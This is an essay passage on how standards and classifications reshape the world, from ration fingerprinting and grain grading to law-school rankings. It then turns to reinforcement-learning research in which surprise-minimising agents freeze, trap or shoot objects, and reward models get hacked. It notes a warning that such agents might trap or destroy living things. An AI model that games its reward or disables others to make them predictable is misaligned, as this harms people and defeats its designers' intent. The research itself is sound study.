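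Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang's *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity* (2017) compares how well states know their people by measuring how accurately their censuses record ages. People tend to give round numbers when nobody can check, so a census with far too many 40-year-olds suggests poor records. The paper links better records to stronger taxation and more public goods, which are easier to pay for when officials can tell who has not contributed. This is a serious objection to treating legibility as merely a tool of oppression, though well-run states can also afford better censuses, so the causation may partly run the other way.

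DeLong thinks Scott is right about central planning but finds it odd that he barely acknowledges Friedrich Hayek, who made the argument earlier. Hayek, an Austrian economist, had argued before the Second World War that planners could never gather the scattered knowledge that people on the spot use every day. DeLong's complaint is mostly about credit, but it also affects the choice of remedy, because Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to people trading in markets. Scott is less hopeful about markets, because large companies also want uniform goods and workers, and markets have produced many standards of their own.

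DeLong also wonders why Scott opens the book with German forests rather than English farming, where systematic experiments taught people how to rotate crops and keep soil fertile. In a 2017 review, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander similarly asked whether the book had picked out the failures of ambitious planning and passed over its successes. I think this is the hardest criticism to answer from the book alone, because readers can't learn from a collection of disasters how often simplification ends in one.

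### Fingerprints and food rations

A recent case from India, unlike Scott's examples, has a control group. India's Public Distribution System sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people through local dealers. In the state of Jharkhand, dealers and officials were diverting more than 80% of the grain in the early 2000s and about 20% by early 2017. The government then began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, a national database that links each resident's 12-digit number to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph.

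Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, tested the check in an experiment across 132 administrative blocks. They had 87 blocks, chosen at random, introduce it first while the other 45 went on as before, and they surveyed households in both groups. The check did not reduce the theft of grain. It made collecting rations more trouble for everybody, and people who had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card at the start lost about 10% of their benefits on average.

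The check was meant to stop impersonation, but at most 3% of ration cards were fake, so impersonation was rare and the check failed to reduce theft. Dealers commonly stole by handing over 18 kilograms and recording 20. A fingerprint reader cannot detect this, and it can turn away a labourer whose fingertips have worn smooth.

The state also cancelled ration cards that had no linked number, calling them fake and recording their removal as a gain in accuracy. Its own counts of these cards ranged from 300,000 to more than a million. The researchers' survey found that most of them belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than average.

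The savings came from a further reform in July 2017. Under this policy, called reconciliation, the government used the new digital records to decide how much grain to send to each dealer. If the records showed that a customer had not collected her 20 kilograms in June, the dealer should still have them, so the government would send 20 kilograms less in July. It also applied the rule to past months. According to the records, the average dealer in the 87 blocks was holding over 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, roughly a month's supply, but many dealers had already sold some or all of it.

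Deliveries in those blocks fell by about 38%. Over the four months of the policy, cardholders bore 49% of the reduction and dealers bore the rest. In the first month, another 1.6 million people received nothing. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

*Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by the economist Jean Drèze and two colleagues, disputes how the researchers presented this. The randomised experiment tested only the fingerprint check, which had brought "pain without gain". The evidence that theft fell comes from comparing the months before and after July 2017, and the effect had largely faded within three months. Drèze describes the drop as a one-time recovery of grain that dealers had stolen earlier. After four months of complaints, the government suspended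 the policy until August 2018. Muralidharan and colleagues have defended their reading and argue that the policy might have spared recipients if it had ignored old stocks, which Drèze considers speculative. The two sides agree on most of the facts, including the harm to recipients.

They also agree that theft had fallen substantially before fingerprint scanning began. Drèze attributes this to reforms such as computerised records on a public website and campaigns that taught people how much grain they were owed. Those reforms also made the system more legible, to the people who used it as well as to officials. They reduced both theft and wrongful exclusion, so reducing one does not have to increase the other.

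### From officials to artificial agents

The bookkeeping is the part of this history that applies most directly to AI agents. A forester, a tax assessor and a sorting robot all work from a partial description, and what it omits can deteriorate without affecting how their work is scored. This requires no malice or even a human mind, but it does require enough power to change the world. AI agents' power differs from that of states in several ways.

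Much of what Scott describes began with taxation. States needed to collect money from large numbers of people at low cost, and rulers could not remove that need. The designers of an AI agent, by contrast, choose its score and can change it quickly.

Governments could also use police and soldiers, whereas an agent can do only what its permissions and connections allow. That is a real limit, but an institution can do a great deal without force. In Jharkhand, nobody had to arrest a widow whose fingerprints failed to scan, because she had nowhere else to get subsidised grain. An agent that controlled access to something people needed could put them in the same position.

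An AI agent usually gets feedback much faster than a forester did. A forester who planted spruce in 1800 on an 80-year cycle did not live to see the harvest or the second crop, while a robot in a recycling plant can see next week's deliveries. Faster feedback should make mistakes easier to catch, if somebody is measuring the harm. In Jharkhand the harm was obvious within a month, but public complaints stopped the policy, and the delivery records alone would have shown a saving. Fast feedback also makes it easier for a learner to discover that changing the world improves its score.

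Officials who had staked a promotion on a plan had good reason to hide its failure. The people who buy and run software have a similar incentive, though the software itself does not. In September 2017, for example, the government of Jharkhand listed the cancellation of "fake" ration cards among its major achievements.

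## How standards reshaped goods, workplaces and conduct

In Scott's examples of forests and villages, government officials chose the categories and could force people to comply. Standards in trade and work often spread without such officials. Merchants, farmers, engineers and magazine editors each adjust to what pays, and whatever fits the standard replaces what doesn't, sometimes within a few years.

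### Wheat without owners

In the 1840s farmers in the American Midwest sent their grain to market in sacks. Cronon's *Nature's Metropolis*, a 1991 history of Chicago, explains that a farmer who shipped wheat from Illinois to New York still owned it when it arrived, and could have found it in the same sacks in a Manhattan warehouse. Buyers examined a sample and paid according to how plump and clean the grain was.

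Railways and steam-powered elevators made this way of trading look expensive. An elevator was a tall warehouse in which a belt of buckets carried loose grain to the top and chutes dropped it into bins. In Chicago it cost half a cent to move a bushel from a railway car to a ship. In St. Louis, where labourers carried sacks on their shoulders, handling added six to eight cents. But small, separately owned lots did not suit elevators, because the owner of an elevator lost money whenever a bin stood half empty because it held only one farmer's wheat.

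In 1856 the Chicago Board of Trade, a private association of merchants, divided wheat into three categories and set a standard of quality for each. A farmer who delivered a load now got a receipt for the same quantity of the same grade, from any farm. Elevators could mix different farmers' grain in the same bin, and traders could buy and sell receipts without moving the grain. By 1860 there were ten grades of wheat. No. 1 spring wheat weighed more than 59 pounds a bushel, No. 2 weighed 56 to 59, and anything lighter was graded "Rejected", which still sold, but for much less.

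The grades changed how farmers behaved by giving them a reason to clean their wheat, since inspectors could now mark a load down. In 1852, before the grades, four farmers arrived in Chicago with very different wheat. One load had sprouted, one was dirty, one was good wheat that its owner had deliberately mixed with dirt and chaff, and one was clean and prime. All four sold for between 47 and 50 cents a bushel, so the fourth farmer had wasted the effort of cleaning. Chicago wheat had such a poor reputation in the East that merchants passed it off as Wisconsin's best. By one newspaper's account, they were selling four times as much of that grade in New York as Wisconsin had grown.

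Grading also let elevator operators profit by mixing wheat. In Cronon's example, an operator has 1,000 bushels at 59 pounds, the top of No. 2, and 1,000 bushels of Rejected wheat at 55 pounds. Mixing them gives 2,000 bushels at 57 pounds, which all count as No. 2. If No. 2 sells for ten cents more than Rejected, the operator has made $100. The operator could go further than Cronon's example and mix the same heavy wheat with 3,000 bushels of the light, which would bring the mixture to exactly 56 pounds and the gain to $300. This mixture is more uniform than the wheat that came off the farms, so the category fits it better, but all of it is as poor as the category allows.

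Farmers felt that operators had stolen this money from them, though they found it hard to explain how, since no elevator could work without some mixing. A farmer whose wheat fell an ounce short of 56 pounds might lose ten cents a bushel, or $50 on a family's crop of 500 bushels. But farmers also gained a great deal. They could sell in midwinter and borrow against contracts for later delivery, and many more of them could reach a distant market.

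The boundaries between grades could even make a lower grade more expensive than a higher one. In June 1868 a group of traders bought up contracts for No. 2 spring wheat and much of the wheat itself. Other traders who had promised to deliver No. 2 could not find any, and its price rose above that of No. 1. Some of these sellers bought the better wheat and had it graded down. Cronon thinks probably nobody foresaw such consequences when elevators first took grain out of its sacks.

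### A tomato for the machine

Californian growers who supplied tomatoes to the canneries used to send pickers through each field several times, because the fruit ripened at different times. Most of the pickers came from Mexico under the Bracero programme, a guest-worker scheme that ended in 1964. A harvesting machine can go through a field only once, because it cuts the whole plant off at the ground. Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, and Coby Lorenzen, an engineer there, began work on such a machine in 1949, but for ten years the tomatoes were unsuited to it. Carolyn de la Peña (2013), a scholar of American studies, writes that some varieties burst against the blades, some clung to the vine until the shaker pulped them, and others survived the machine but collapsed under the weight of the fruit above them in the bin.

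Hanna had to learn to "look at a plant mechanically" and put toughness before flavour. According to The Henry Ford's *Mechanizing the Tomato Harvest*, breeders wanted firm fruit that ripened at about the same time, came off the vine easily and had an oblong shape, which reduced rolling and bruising. In 1959 the two men finally had a tomato and a machine that suited each other.

The farms changed next. The machine needed flat land and steady irrigation, so tomato growing moved towards Fresno. Each machine cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which only farms with a large acreage could recoup. *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015) reports that the canneries refitted their plants to take machine-picked fruit and stopped paying a premium for hand-picked fruit. Machines picked about 1 percent of the crop in 1963 and 95 percent in 1968. According to *The Status of Labor-saving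 Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting* (Huffman, 2012), harvesting a ton of tomatoes took 5.3 hours by hand, 2.9 hours with the early machines, and 0.4 hours after electronic colour sorters had replaced most of the people who rode on the machine picking out green fruit. California produced 3 million tons in 1965 and about 12 million in 2010.

Sources differ on how many growers this drove out. Carlisle-Cummins reports that 4,428 of 5,000 went out of business within five years and gives the loss as 82 percent, though those figures work out to 89 percent. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in the 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, writes that the number fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. By either count, the number of growers fell by more than four-fifths. Both sources give an estimate of 32,000 jobs lost.

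The figure for jobs should be treated with more caution. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, consider the overall effect on farm labour unknown, because the cheaper crop also created work in processing plants. Growers were about to lose most of their guest workers anyway, and without the machine the industry might have moved to Mexico. Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated a gross social return of about 1,000 percent on the money spent developing the harvester. They calculated that the benefits would still have been large if the displaced workers had been compensated for their lost wages. The workers received no compensation and had no union to demand it.

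Winner points out that nobody had plotted against small farmers. Hanna and Lorenzen wanted a machine that worked, the canneries wanted cheap tomatoes, and each grower wanted to stay in business. Ernst Blackwelder, the machinist who built the first commercial harvesters, said that growers who could not "grow for the machine" "fell by the wayside". Much of the change therefore came through selection. The average farm came to suit the harvester partly because farms that didn't suit it had disappeared. Training can select an AI system's behaviour in much the same way.

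### Enveloping

In robotics, a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work. The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses *enveloping* to mean building environments around what machines can handle, and his example in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014) is the dishwasher. People load the dishes into a box where hot water and a rotating arm are enough to clean them, so engineers did not have to build a robot that could wash a wine glass at a sink as a person does.

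Orchards are also changing to suit machines. Charlton and colleagues describe an experimental apple-picking robot that finds fruit with a camera and pulls it off with a vacuum gripper. One arm picks an apple a second, whereas a worker on a platform takes about a second and a half. But its developers tested it on trees they had grown on V-shaped trellises, pruned to about 25 centimetres wide and thinned so each apple hung by itself. The speed therefore depends on both the robot and the trees. Huffman notes that branches and unripe fruit can block a machine's view on an ordinary tree.

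An experimental cherry harvester needs short, Y-shaped trees instead of conventional ones 20 to 25 feet tall. It also picks the cherries without their stems, and Huffman reports research suggesting that shoppers can get used to this. In Florida, fresh-market tomatoes have traditionally needed stakes, which get in a harvester's way. Central Florida Ag News' *Growers Hope Machine-Harvestable Tomatoes Can Help Lower Labor Costs* describes new varieties bred to grow without them.

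Pruning a tree is often cheaper than building a robot that can see through leaves, and people pay for whichever is cheaper. In an orchard, the grower makes that choice, bears the expense and can replant if the robot works poorly. Redesigning a street for delivery robots would be harder to defend, because most people who use the street never bought one. Floridi compares people and their machines to a couple in which one partner does more and more of the housework but is rigid and intolerant of mistakes, while the other is flexible and increasingly lazy. Because the flexible partner does all the adapting, the rigid one ends up shaping the household without trying to.

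### Law schools and the formula

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed people who worked in the schools about the effects of the rankings, and published their findings in 2007 as *Rankings and Reactivity*. At that time, surveys of reputation made up 40 percent of a school's score, selectivity 25 percent, graduates' employment 20 percent and resources 15 percent. Half of the selectivity score came from students' results on the LSAT, the standard admission test.

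The schools that fit the formula badly were those whose purpose it left out. A school might take in older students with middling test scores and train them to be good public defenders. Those scores would count against the school under the formula, which did not measure most of what it did well.

Schools studied the formula to see which numbers they could change, and test scores were among the easiest. Deans moved scholarship money from students who needed it to applicants with high scores. For years the magazine counted only full-time students' scores, so some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes. Some spent heavily on glossy brochures for the judges, lawyers and academics who filled in the reputation surveys. Others gave their own graduates short-term jobs so they would count as employed.

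A school's rank also helped produce the reputation it was supposed to measure, much as a bank's forecast that a borrower will default can help cause the default. The reputation surveys asked people to rate nearly 200 schools, most of which they hardly knew, and Espeland and Sauder found that some respondents relied on the previous rankings.

The rankings gave applicants a comparison that the schools had never provided, and those with high scores got a cheaper education. Applicants with lower scores and little money were left worse off, as were schools with unusual missions. Spokane Journal's *Law schools try to bend published rankings, study finds* summarises a later study by the same two sociologists, which found that schools devoted to public service or to disadvantaged students had to compromise those aims or lose their standing as good law schools. The magazine wasn't particularly trying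 to make law schools alike, and many deans disliked the rankings, but a dean who ignored them risked losing applicants to schools that didn't.

### People who respond and people who do not fit

Unlike a bushel of wheat graded No. 2, a law school's staff know their rank and can act on it, as can most people who have been classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking called the result a *looping effect*. Experts define a kind of person, and the people they put in that class learn what it implies and change how they behave or see themselves. The experts then find that their description no longer fits, and revise it.

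Hacking's best-known case is multiple personality. Around 1970 the diagnosis was rare. Books, films and a group of committed therapists then made it familiar, and by the mid-1980s there were thousands of patients in North America. Early patients typically had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was about 17, and clinicians came to expect this. In 1994 American psychiatrists renamed and redefined the condition. Some of the increase may have come from doctors recognising cases they had previously missed, so the loop may not explain all of it.

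People can also resist a classification. Doctors once classed homosexuality as a disorder. Gay people organised against this classification and helped get it removed from the American psychiatric manual in 1973. Hacking therefore called people moving targets for anyone who classifies them.

Looping assumes that there is a class for a person to grow into or reject. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examine lives that fit no available class. Under apartheid, South Africa's government assigned every citizen a race, which determined where they could live and study and whom they could marry. Sandra Laing was born in 1955 to white parents but had dark skin and tightly curled hair. When she was ten, her school expelled her and officials reclassified her as Coloured, the state's term for people of mixed ancestry, so she legally belonged to a different race from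 her parents. After the law changed, her parents had her reclassified as white. As a teenager she ran away with a black man, whom she could not legally marry because she was classified as white.

Bowker and Star use the word *torque* for the twisting of a life when a classification pulls it one way and experience pulls it another. People in South Africa could appeal their classification, but a successful appeal could only move them to another category. Bowker and Star argue that every standard favours some point of view and silences others. Since nobody can avoid this, they think people should keep classifying, but those who design standards should look for the people left out.

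### When a standard is worth having

In February 1904, fire crews from Washington, Philadelphia and New York came to help fight a fire in central Baltimore, but many found their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. About 1,500 buildings burned. The following year, the National Fire Protection Association adopted a standard coupling. Cities that changed their hydrants to match were altering the world to fit a category, and little of value seems to have been lost.

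Standards of this kind let strangers work together without inspecting or negotiating everything afresh. A merchant in New York could buy 5,000 bushels of Chicago No. 2 by telegraph without seeing them. Handling alone became at least five and a half cents a bushel cheaper, for wheat that often sold for less than a dollar. Much of that saving came from ignoring differences between one farm's wheat and another's, so objecting to simplification itself would mean objecting to the saving too. A fairer test of a standard is whether the differences it removed had mattered to anyone, and whether those people could do anything about it.

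People and institutions subject to a standard might try to leave it. In the 1860s a farmer in Illinois could rarely choose a grain elevator, because each had an exclusive contract with the railway that supplied it. The state's new constitution of 1870 made railways deliver to any elevator the shipper wanted. Law schools have more difficulty leaving a ranking. In November 2022 Yale's law school, which U.S. News & World Report had always placed first, stopped supplying the magazine with data, and dozens of others followed. The magazine kept ranking them from public records. Yale could have dropped off the list without much harm, but a school that depended on its rank to attract students could not.

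Protest can also get a standard revised. The Yale boycott did not get schools out of the rankings, but the magazine responded by changing its formula to stop rewarding schools for how much they spent per student. Illinois kept Chicago's grades but took inspection away from the Board of Trade, required elevators to publish how much grain they held, and banned them from mixing grades without permission. Cronon reports that by 1874 eastern ports accepted Chicago's grades without dispute. Grain traders had drafted much of this reform because buyers who distrusted the grades would take their business elsewhere. Elevator operators, who profited from the grading system's flaws, had apparently bribed legislators to weaken an earlier law.

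Some people need an exception to a rule more than they need a new rule. Star, who was allergic to onions, wrote in 1991 about ordering a hamburger without them at McDonald's. The kitchen could make one, but it took so long that she began ordering the standard burger and scraping the onions off. When an exception is this slow to get, the person has to adapt instead. Exceptions can also be expensive to provide, which is why grain elevators stopped storing each farmer's wheat separately. Growers of organic grain still pay for separate storage because some buyers will cover the cost.

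Revising a standard depends on complaints, but a standard tends to remove the people most likely to complain. Illinois farmers were still growing wheat in 1870 and had votes, whereas most of California's small tomato growers were gone by 1967. Activists sued the University of California in 1979 for spending public money on research that harmed family farms. They won at first but lost on appeal ten years later, when machines had been picking nearly the whole crop for two decades.

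## Agents trained to make their surroundings predictable

Elevator operators made things more uniform to increase profit, and law school deans did so to improve their schools' rank. A few researchers have built AI agents that are rewarded only for predictability. Experiments with these agents can show whether they pursue that reward by learning about their surroundings, changing them, or doing something else.

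### A reward for familiar states

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring more reward. The reward usually measures progress on a task. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, replaced it with a reward for reaching familiar states. Their agent keeps a statistical model, p, of the states it has met so far in the current episode. When it reaches a state s, it receives

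r(s) = log p(s)

With base-2 logarithms, a state that the model assigns a probability of 0.9 scores −0.15, and one it assigns 0.01 scores −6.6. The model then updates to include the new state. An agent can therefore raise its later scores by settling into a routine early, and the agent whose states vary least gets the highest total.

Berseth and colleagues trained agents to make their surroundings predictable in simulated worlds that become disorderly if left alone. In Tetris, where falling blocks pile up, the agent learned to play almost perfectly without seeing the score, because keeping the board clear makes it look much the same from one moment to the next. In the shooting game Doom, the agent dodged fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge, whereas agents rewarded for novelty jumped off.

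The agent could also accept surprise now to avoid it later. In one maze, enemies chased it, and it could escape only through doors whose positions changed between episodes. Searching for the doors was unfamiliar and so lowered its reward. Once the researchers added a bonus for exploring, the agent searched anyway, then stayed in the safe room beyond the doors.

In another test, the agent quite literally made the world match its model. Before play began, the researchers filled its record of past states with a Tetris board of their own design, such as a checkerboard. The agent then placed its blocks to reproduce the pattern. The researchers intended this as a simple way to teach by example, and it works because the agent is rewarded for familiar patterns whether they came from its own experience or from someone else.

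### The quiet room

In a world where nothing happens by itself, the agent can score well by standing still. Researchers call this the *dark-room problem*, because an agent that minimises surprise has no reason to leave a dark, empty room. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) put a SMiRL agent in a small maze with one exit. At its best, it got out in about 1% of episodes, while two novelty-seeking agents learned to get out every time.

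Hiding is a fairly harmless outcome for anyone worried about agents that reshape the world, but researchers who want capable agents have tried to prevent it. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that either seeks or avoids surprise, depending on which gives it more control over how much surprise it meets. Furutanpey and Dustdar use a single reward for both, equal to the information the agent gains about how the world works minus a penalty for actions with random results. The agent first seeks surprises it can learn to explain, and when nothing is left to learn, it prefers the actions with the least random results.

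This agent found the maze's exit in 79% of episodes at its peak, but this fell to 4% late in training as the maze became familiar. In a second test, with butterflies that moved at random, it caught about 3.5 per episode, compared with 2.7 for SMiRL and 2.3 for an agent that moved at random. Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute the catching mainly to novelty, because each capture brought the agent into a situation it had met less often, so the result may not show an agent removing things because they are unpredictable.

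### Beliefs about things out of sight

An earlier attempt to solve the dark-room problem made agents account for parts of the world they could not see. In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave an agent a camera with a limited view and a *latent state model*, which learns from the images to represent things that may be out of view. At each step the model produces a belief, q, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the surroundings. When a moving object leaves the picture, the belief spreads over more of its possible positions. The agent also keeps q̄, the average of its beliefs over the episode so far.

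A model can represent moving objects only if it has data about them, so a separate policy, or rule for choosing actions, explores the places where several versions of the model disagree. The policy that the researchers wanted to study then learns from one of these rewards:

- Certainty reward: −H(q)
- Niche reward: −H(q, q̄)
- Main reward: −KL(q‖q̄) = H(q) − H(q, q̄)

H(q) is the entropy of the current belief, which measures how uncertain the agent is about the present. H(q, q̄) is the expected surprise of a state drawn from the current belief, measured under the average belief. The KL divergence is H(q, q̄) minus H(q), and it is zero when the current belief equals the average one.

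Suppose an object moves at random among four positions, and the agent can ignore it, watch it, or freeze it in place. The table gives each reward in bits after the agent has kept up the behaviour for a long time.

| What the agent does | Certainty reward | Niche reward | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the object | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Watches the object | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Freezes the object | 0 | 0 | 0 |

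An agent that never looks has 2 bits of uncertainty about which of four places the object is in. Watching the object removes the uncertainty about its current location, but the agent's average belief stays spread across the four places because the object still visits all of them. Freezing the object removes both the uncertainty about its location and the spread in the average belief.

An agent trained on the certainty reward gains nothing by freezing an object it can watch all the time. But when there are two objects and the agent has a narrow view, freezing one lets the agent stay certain about both. The niche reward favours freezing even when there is only one object to watch.

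An agent cannot gain those last 2 bits by improving its model. If the object instead cycled through the four positions in a fixed order, an agent that had learned the order would always know where the object was, even without looking. Its niche reward would still be −2, because the object would still be moving. The niche reward therefore goes further than fit. It penalises even change that the agent predicts perfectly, so the agent would still gain by stopping the object.

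Oddly, an agent that never looks at the object gets the maximum main reward. Rhinehart and colleagues allowed for uncertain beliefs to encourage the agent to explore and perhaps find a better niche. If the ignorant agent glimpses the object once, its reward falls, because its belief becomes more precise while its average belief stays broad. The reward recovers if the agent loses track of the object again or stops it from moving.

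### Watching, hiding and freezing

Rhinehart and colleagues compared the rewards in three games. In TwoRoom, particles drift around a busy room next to an empty one, and the agent can permanently stop any particle in its view by tagging it. In a version of Doom, the agent stands in the middle of a circular arena and can turn and shoot as monsters approach. In the third game, a box bounces around a large 3D room, and the agent can freeze it or trap it against a wall when nearby. For each method, the researchers trained agents from three random seeds and ran 50 episodes with each.

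They also tested a reward for information, which measures how much more certain the agent's belief is after each new image than the model's forecast was. Agents with this reward looked for the moving objects and watched them without interfering. In Doom, they turned until a monster was close and then kept the camera on it, since its movements kept providing new information.

SMiRL agents tended to hide. In TwoRoom, they often went to the empty room and left the particles moving. SMiRL here used the camera images instead of beliefs about the whole world, so nothing out of view reduced the agent's reward.

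Agents with the main reward went to the particles and stopped them, froze the box, and turned steadily around the Doom arena shooting monsters. Agents whose reward combined niche and information did about as well overall, and Rhinehart and colleagues report control close to expert level in several of the games. In the box game, however, these agents pinned the box against a wall without freezing it, so it kept bouncing between the wall and the agent, perhaps because a little movement still provided some information. In Doom, agents with the niche reward alone shot the first monsters they saw, then swung the view back and forth over the area they had just cleared.

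Each method had only three training runs, and the games made freezing easy because the agent could stop a particle with a single action and none of its reward depended on the particles moving. The comparison between the belief-based agents is still informative because they shared the same kind of model and training procedure, and changing the reward formula was enough to turn an agent that watched into one that froze or shot.

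Another comparison is relevant to whether such behaviour is a search for power. The researchers also trained agents to maximise *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. These agents did not learn to control the objects, and in two of the games they only watched them somewhat more often than an agent acting at random.

Rhinehart and colleagues warn against using the niche-based rewards in some settings. They predict that if several robots with such rewards shared an environment, each would probably learn to trap or disable the others to remove its uncertainty about them. They also predict that an agent used around living things without safeguards "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimated that cooperating would reduce future uncertainty more. The exception matters because a person who cooperates with a robot may be easier to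 predict than one who is trying to escape from it.

### Steadier workers and steadier drivers

Researchers have also added a reward for predictability to tasks that involve simulated people. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021) simulated a controller that sets hourly energy prices for office workers to cut the building's bill. They added a small SMiRL reward, which favours days when the workers' energy use resembles that of earlier days. With this reward, the controller learned in about half as many steps, and energy use became more consistent from day to day.

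Both versions of the controller moved energy use away from the expensive hours. With the SMiRL reward, much of it shifted to a sharp peak just before those hours. Arnold and colleagues note that such peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings produced them, and attribute them to a reward that doesn't account for this harm. When the SMiRL reward had about twice its best weight, the controller did worse in the simulation than one with no SMiRL reward.

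A robot whose partner keeps changing strategy could learn how the strategy changes, but this takes a great deal of data. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) suggest that it may be easier to get the partner to stop changing. They therefore reward the robot for doing its task and penalize it whenever the partner's strategy appears to have changed since the last encounter.

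In one simulation, a fast car repeatedly has to pass a slow one before a hazard blocks the middle lane. If the fast car moves left early enough, the other driver keeps to the right next time. Otherwise, the other driver tries to cut it off in whichever lane the fast car last used. Of the agents tested, only the one with the stability reward learned to avoid every collision. It did so by influencing the other driver's behavior, which also made the road safer for that driver.

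The partners in these experiments were programs, which the researchers wrote so that some action by the robot would stabilise their behaviour. People's behaviour may be harder to stabilise. Wang and colleagues suggest that stabilising a human partner's strategy could help robots learn much faster, but they leave open how a robot should do it.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A designer had to add a reward for predictability to each of these systems. The wider worry depends on whether ordinary objectives contain a similar incentive. The most likely place to find one is *model-based* reinforcement learning, a common technique in robotics in which an agent learns a model of what its actions lead to and then practises inside the model. In the *offline* version, all the data come from earlier recordings, so the agent cannot check the model against the world while it trains. It may learn to exploit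 the model's mistakes, for instance by taking an action that the model wrongly predicts will go very well.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, discourage this by training the agent on a penalised reward:

r̃ = r − λu

Here r is the ordinary reward for an action in a given state, u is an estimate of the model's error there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the model predicts 10 points for an unfamiliar shortcut, with u = 4, and 7 points for a familiar route, with u = 0.5. If λ is 1, the shortcut scores 6 after the penalty and the familiar route scores 6.5, so the agent takes the familiar route. Yu and colleagues proved that if u is never smaller than the model's true error and λ is large enough, the penalised total is never higher than the total reward the agent would actually receive.

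This method is still used. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applied it to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5 or below, the agent scored well in the model by exploiting the model's errors, and with λ at 1 it learned behaviour that also worked when tested. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) reproduced the pattern. A stronger penalty kept the agent out of uncertain states and lowered its reward in the model, which brought that reward closer to its reward in a separate simulation.

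Like the certainty reward, the penalty takes points away where the model describes things badly, but it differs in the kind of uncertainty it counts. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), u typically measures uncertainty due to lack of data and leaves out randomness in the world itself. After enough rolls, a model has nothing left to learn about a fair die, even though it still can't predict the next roll, so this kind of penalty gives an agent no reason to stop the die from rolling.

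Some versions do penalise both. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, train an agent to avoid actions whose outcomes might vary widely, whether for lack of data or because the world is random. Under simplifying assumptions, they show that the variance of the value the agent can expect after an action is

K²(σ_A² + σ_E²)

Here σ_A is the randomness in the world, σ_E is the uncertainty from gaps in the model, and K measures how much the agent's prospects depend on what happens next. Of these methods, this one is the closest to a reward for predictability, but K limits it to events that affect the agent's prospects. A robot has a reason to stop a rolling ball that might knock over its cargo, but it can ignore an equally erratic ball on the far side of the room, where K is zero.

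An agent trained on recordings can also learn only those changes to its surroundings that the recordings cover. A robot might learn to clear an unfamiliar mess off the floor if the data include enough tidying. More often it will learn to go around the mess, which is a version of the dark-room problem.

An agent penalized for unfamiliar actions can miss better options. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines, where the data cover only one, which pays out half the time. If the penalty is large enough, the agent plays that machine forever, even if the other is better. An agent trained without the penalty, on many guesses about the second machine, tries it for a while and stays if it pays more. Ni and colleagues extended this approach to 33 standard datasets and matched the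 leading cautious methods, so designers can often do without the penalty.

Researchers have applied similar penalties to language models. In a common form of training, a separate model scores the language model's answers, and the language model can learn to exploit errors in the scores. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) subtracts points when the scoring model is uncertain. A moderate penalty reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in ways its designers did not intend. A penalty five times as large kept the language model from exploring enough to learn a stable strategy.

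### Active inference

Karl Friston's *free energy principle*, a theory from neuroscience, makes the much broader claim that all living things act to avoid surprise. It holds that they survive by minimising free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than their surprise at what they sense. *Active inference* builds on this principle to explain perception and action. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021), which Friston co-wrote, describes two basic ways to avoid surprise, changing one's beliefs and changing the world. These correspond closely to learning and steering. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can revise the expectation or make it come true by turning up the heating.

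Schoeller and colleagues likewise describe technology as people replacing uncertain natural events with predictable systems. If they are right, the pressure to make the world fit one's model has existed as long as life has, and agents built on the same principle would be subject to it too. But the theory has to explain why people and animals don't sit in the dark, where little would surprise them.

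According to Furutanpey and Dustdar, Friston and two co-authors replied to this objection in 2012 by arguing that organisms have built-in expectations that suit their way of life. An animal that expects regular meals would find it very surprising to starve in a dark room. SMiRL has no such expectations, so it can get stuck there. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) is less sure that evolution solved the problem, and argues that an AI agent built to maximise an internal reward would have its own equivalent of the dark room in any state that kept that reward high.

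Friston had argued that keeping sensations predictable also limits how much the hidden state of the world can vary. Rhinehart and colleagues point out that his proof assumes a smooth one-to-one match between states of the world and what the agent observes. The assumption fails for any agent that sees only part of its world. In TwoRoom, the SMiRL agent's view became still while the particles in the other room kept moving. *Maximal Algorithmic Caliber and Algorithmic Causal Network Inference* (2020) finds the principle confusing and its extension to action "even less clear".

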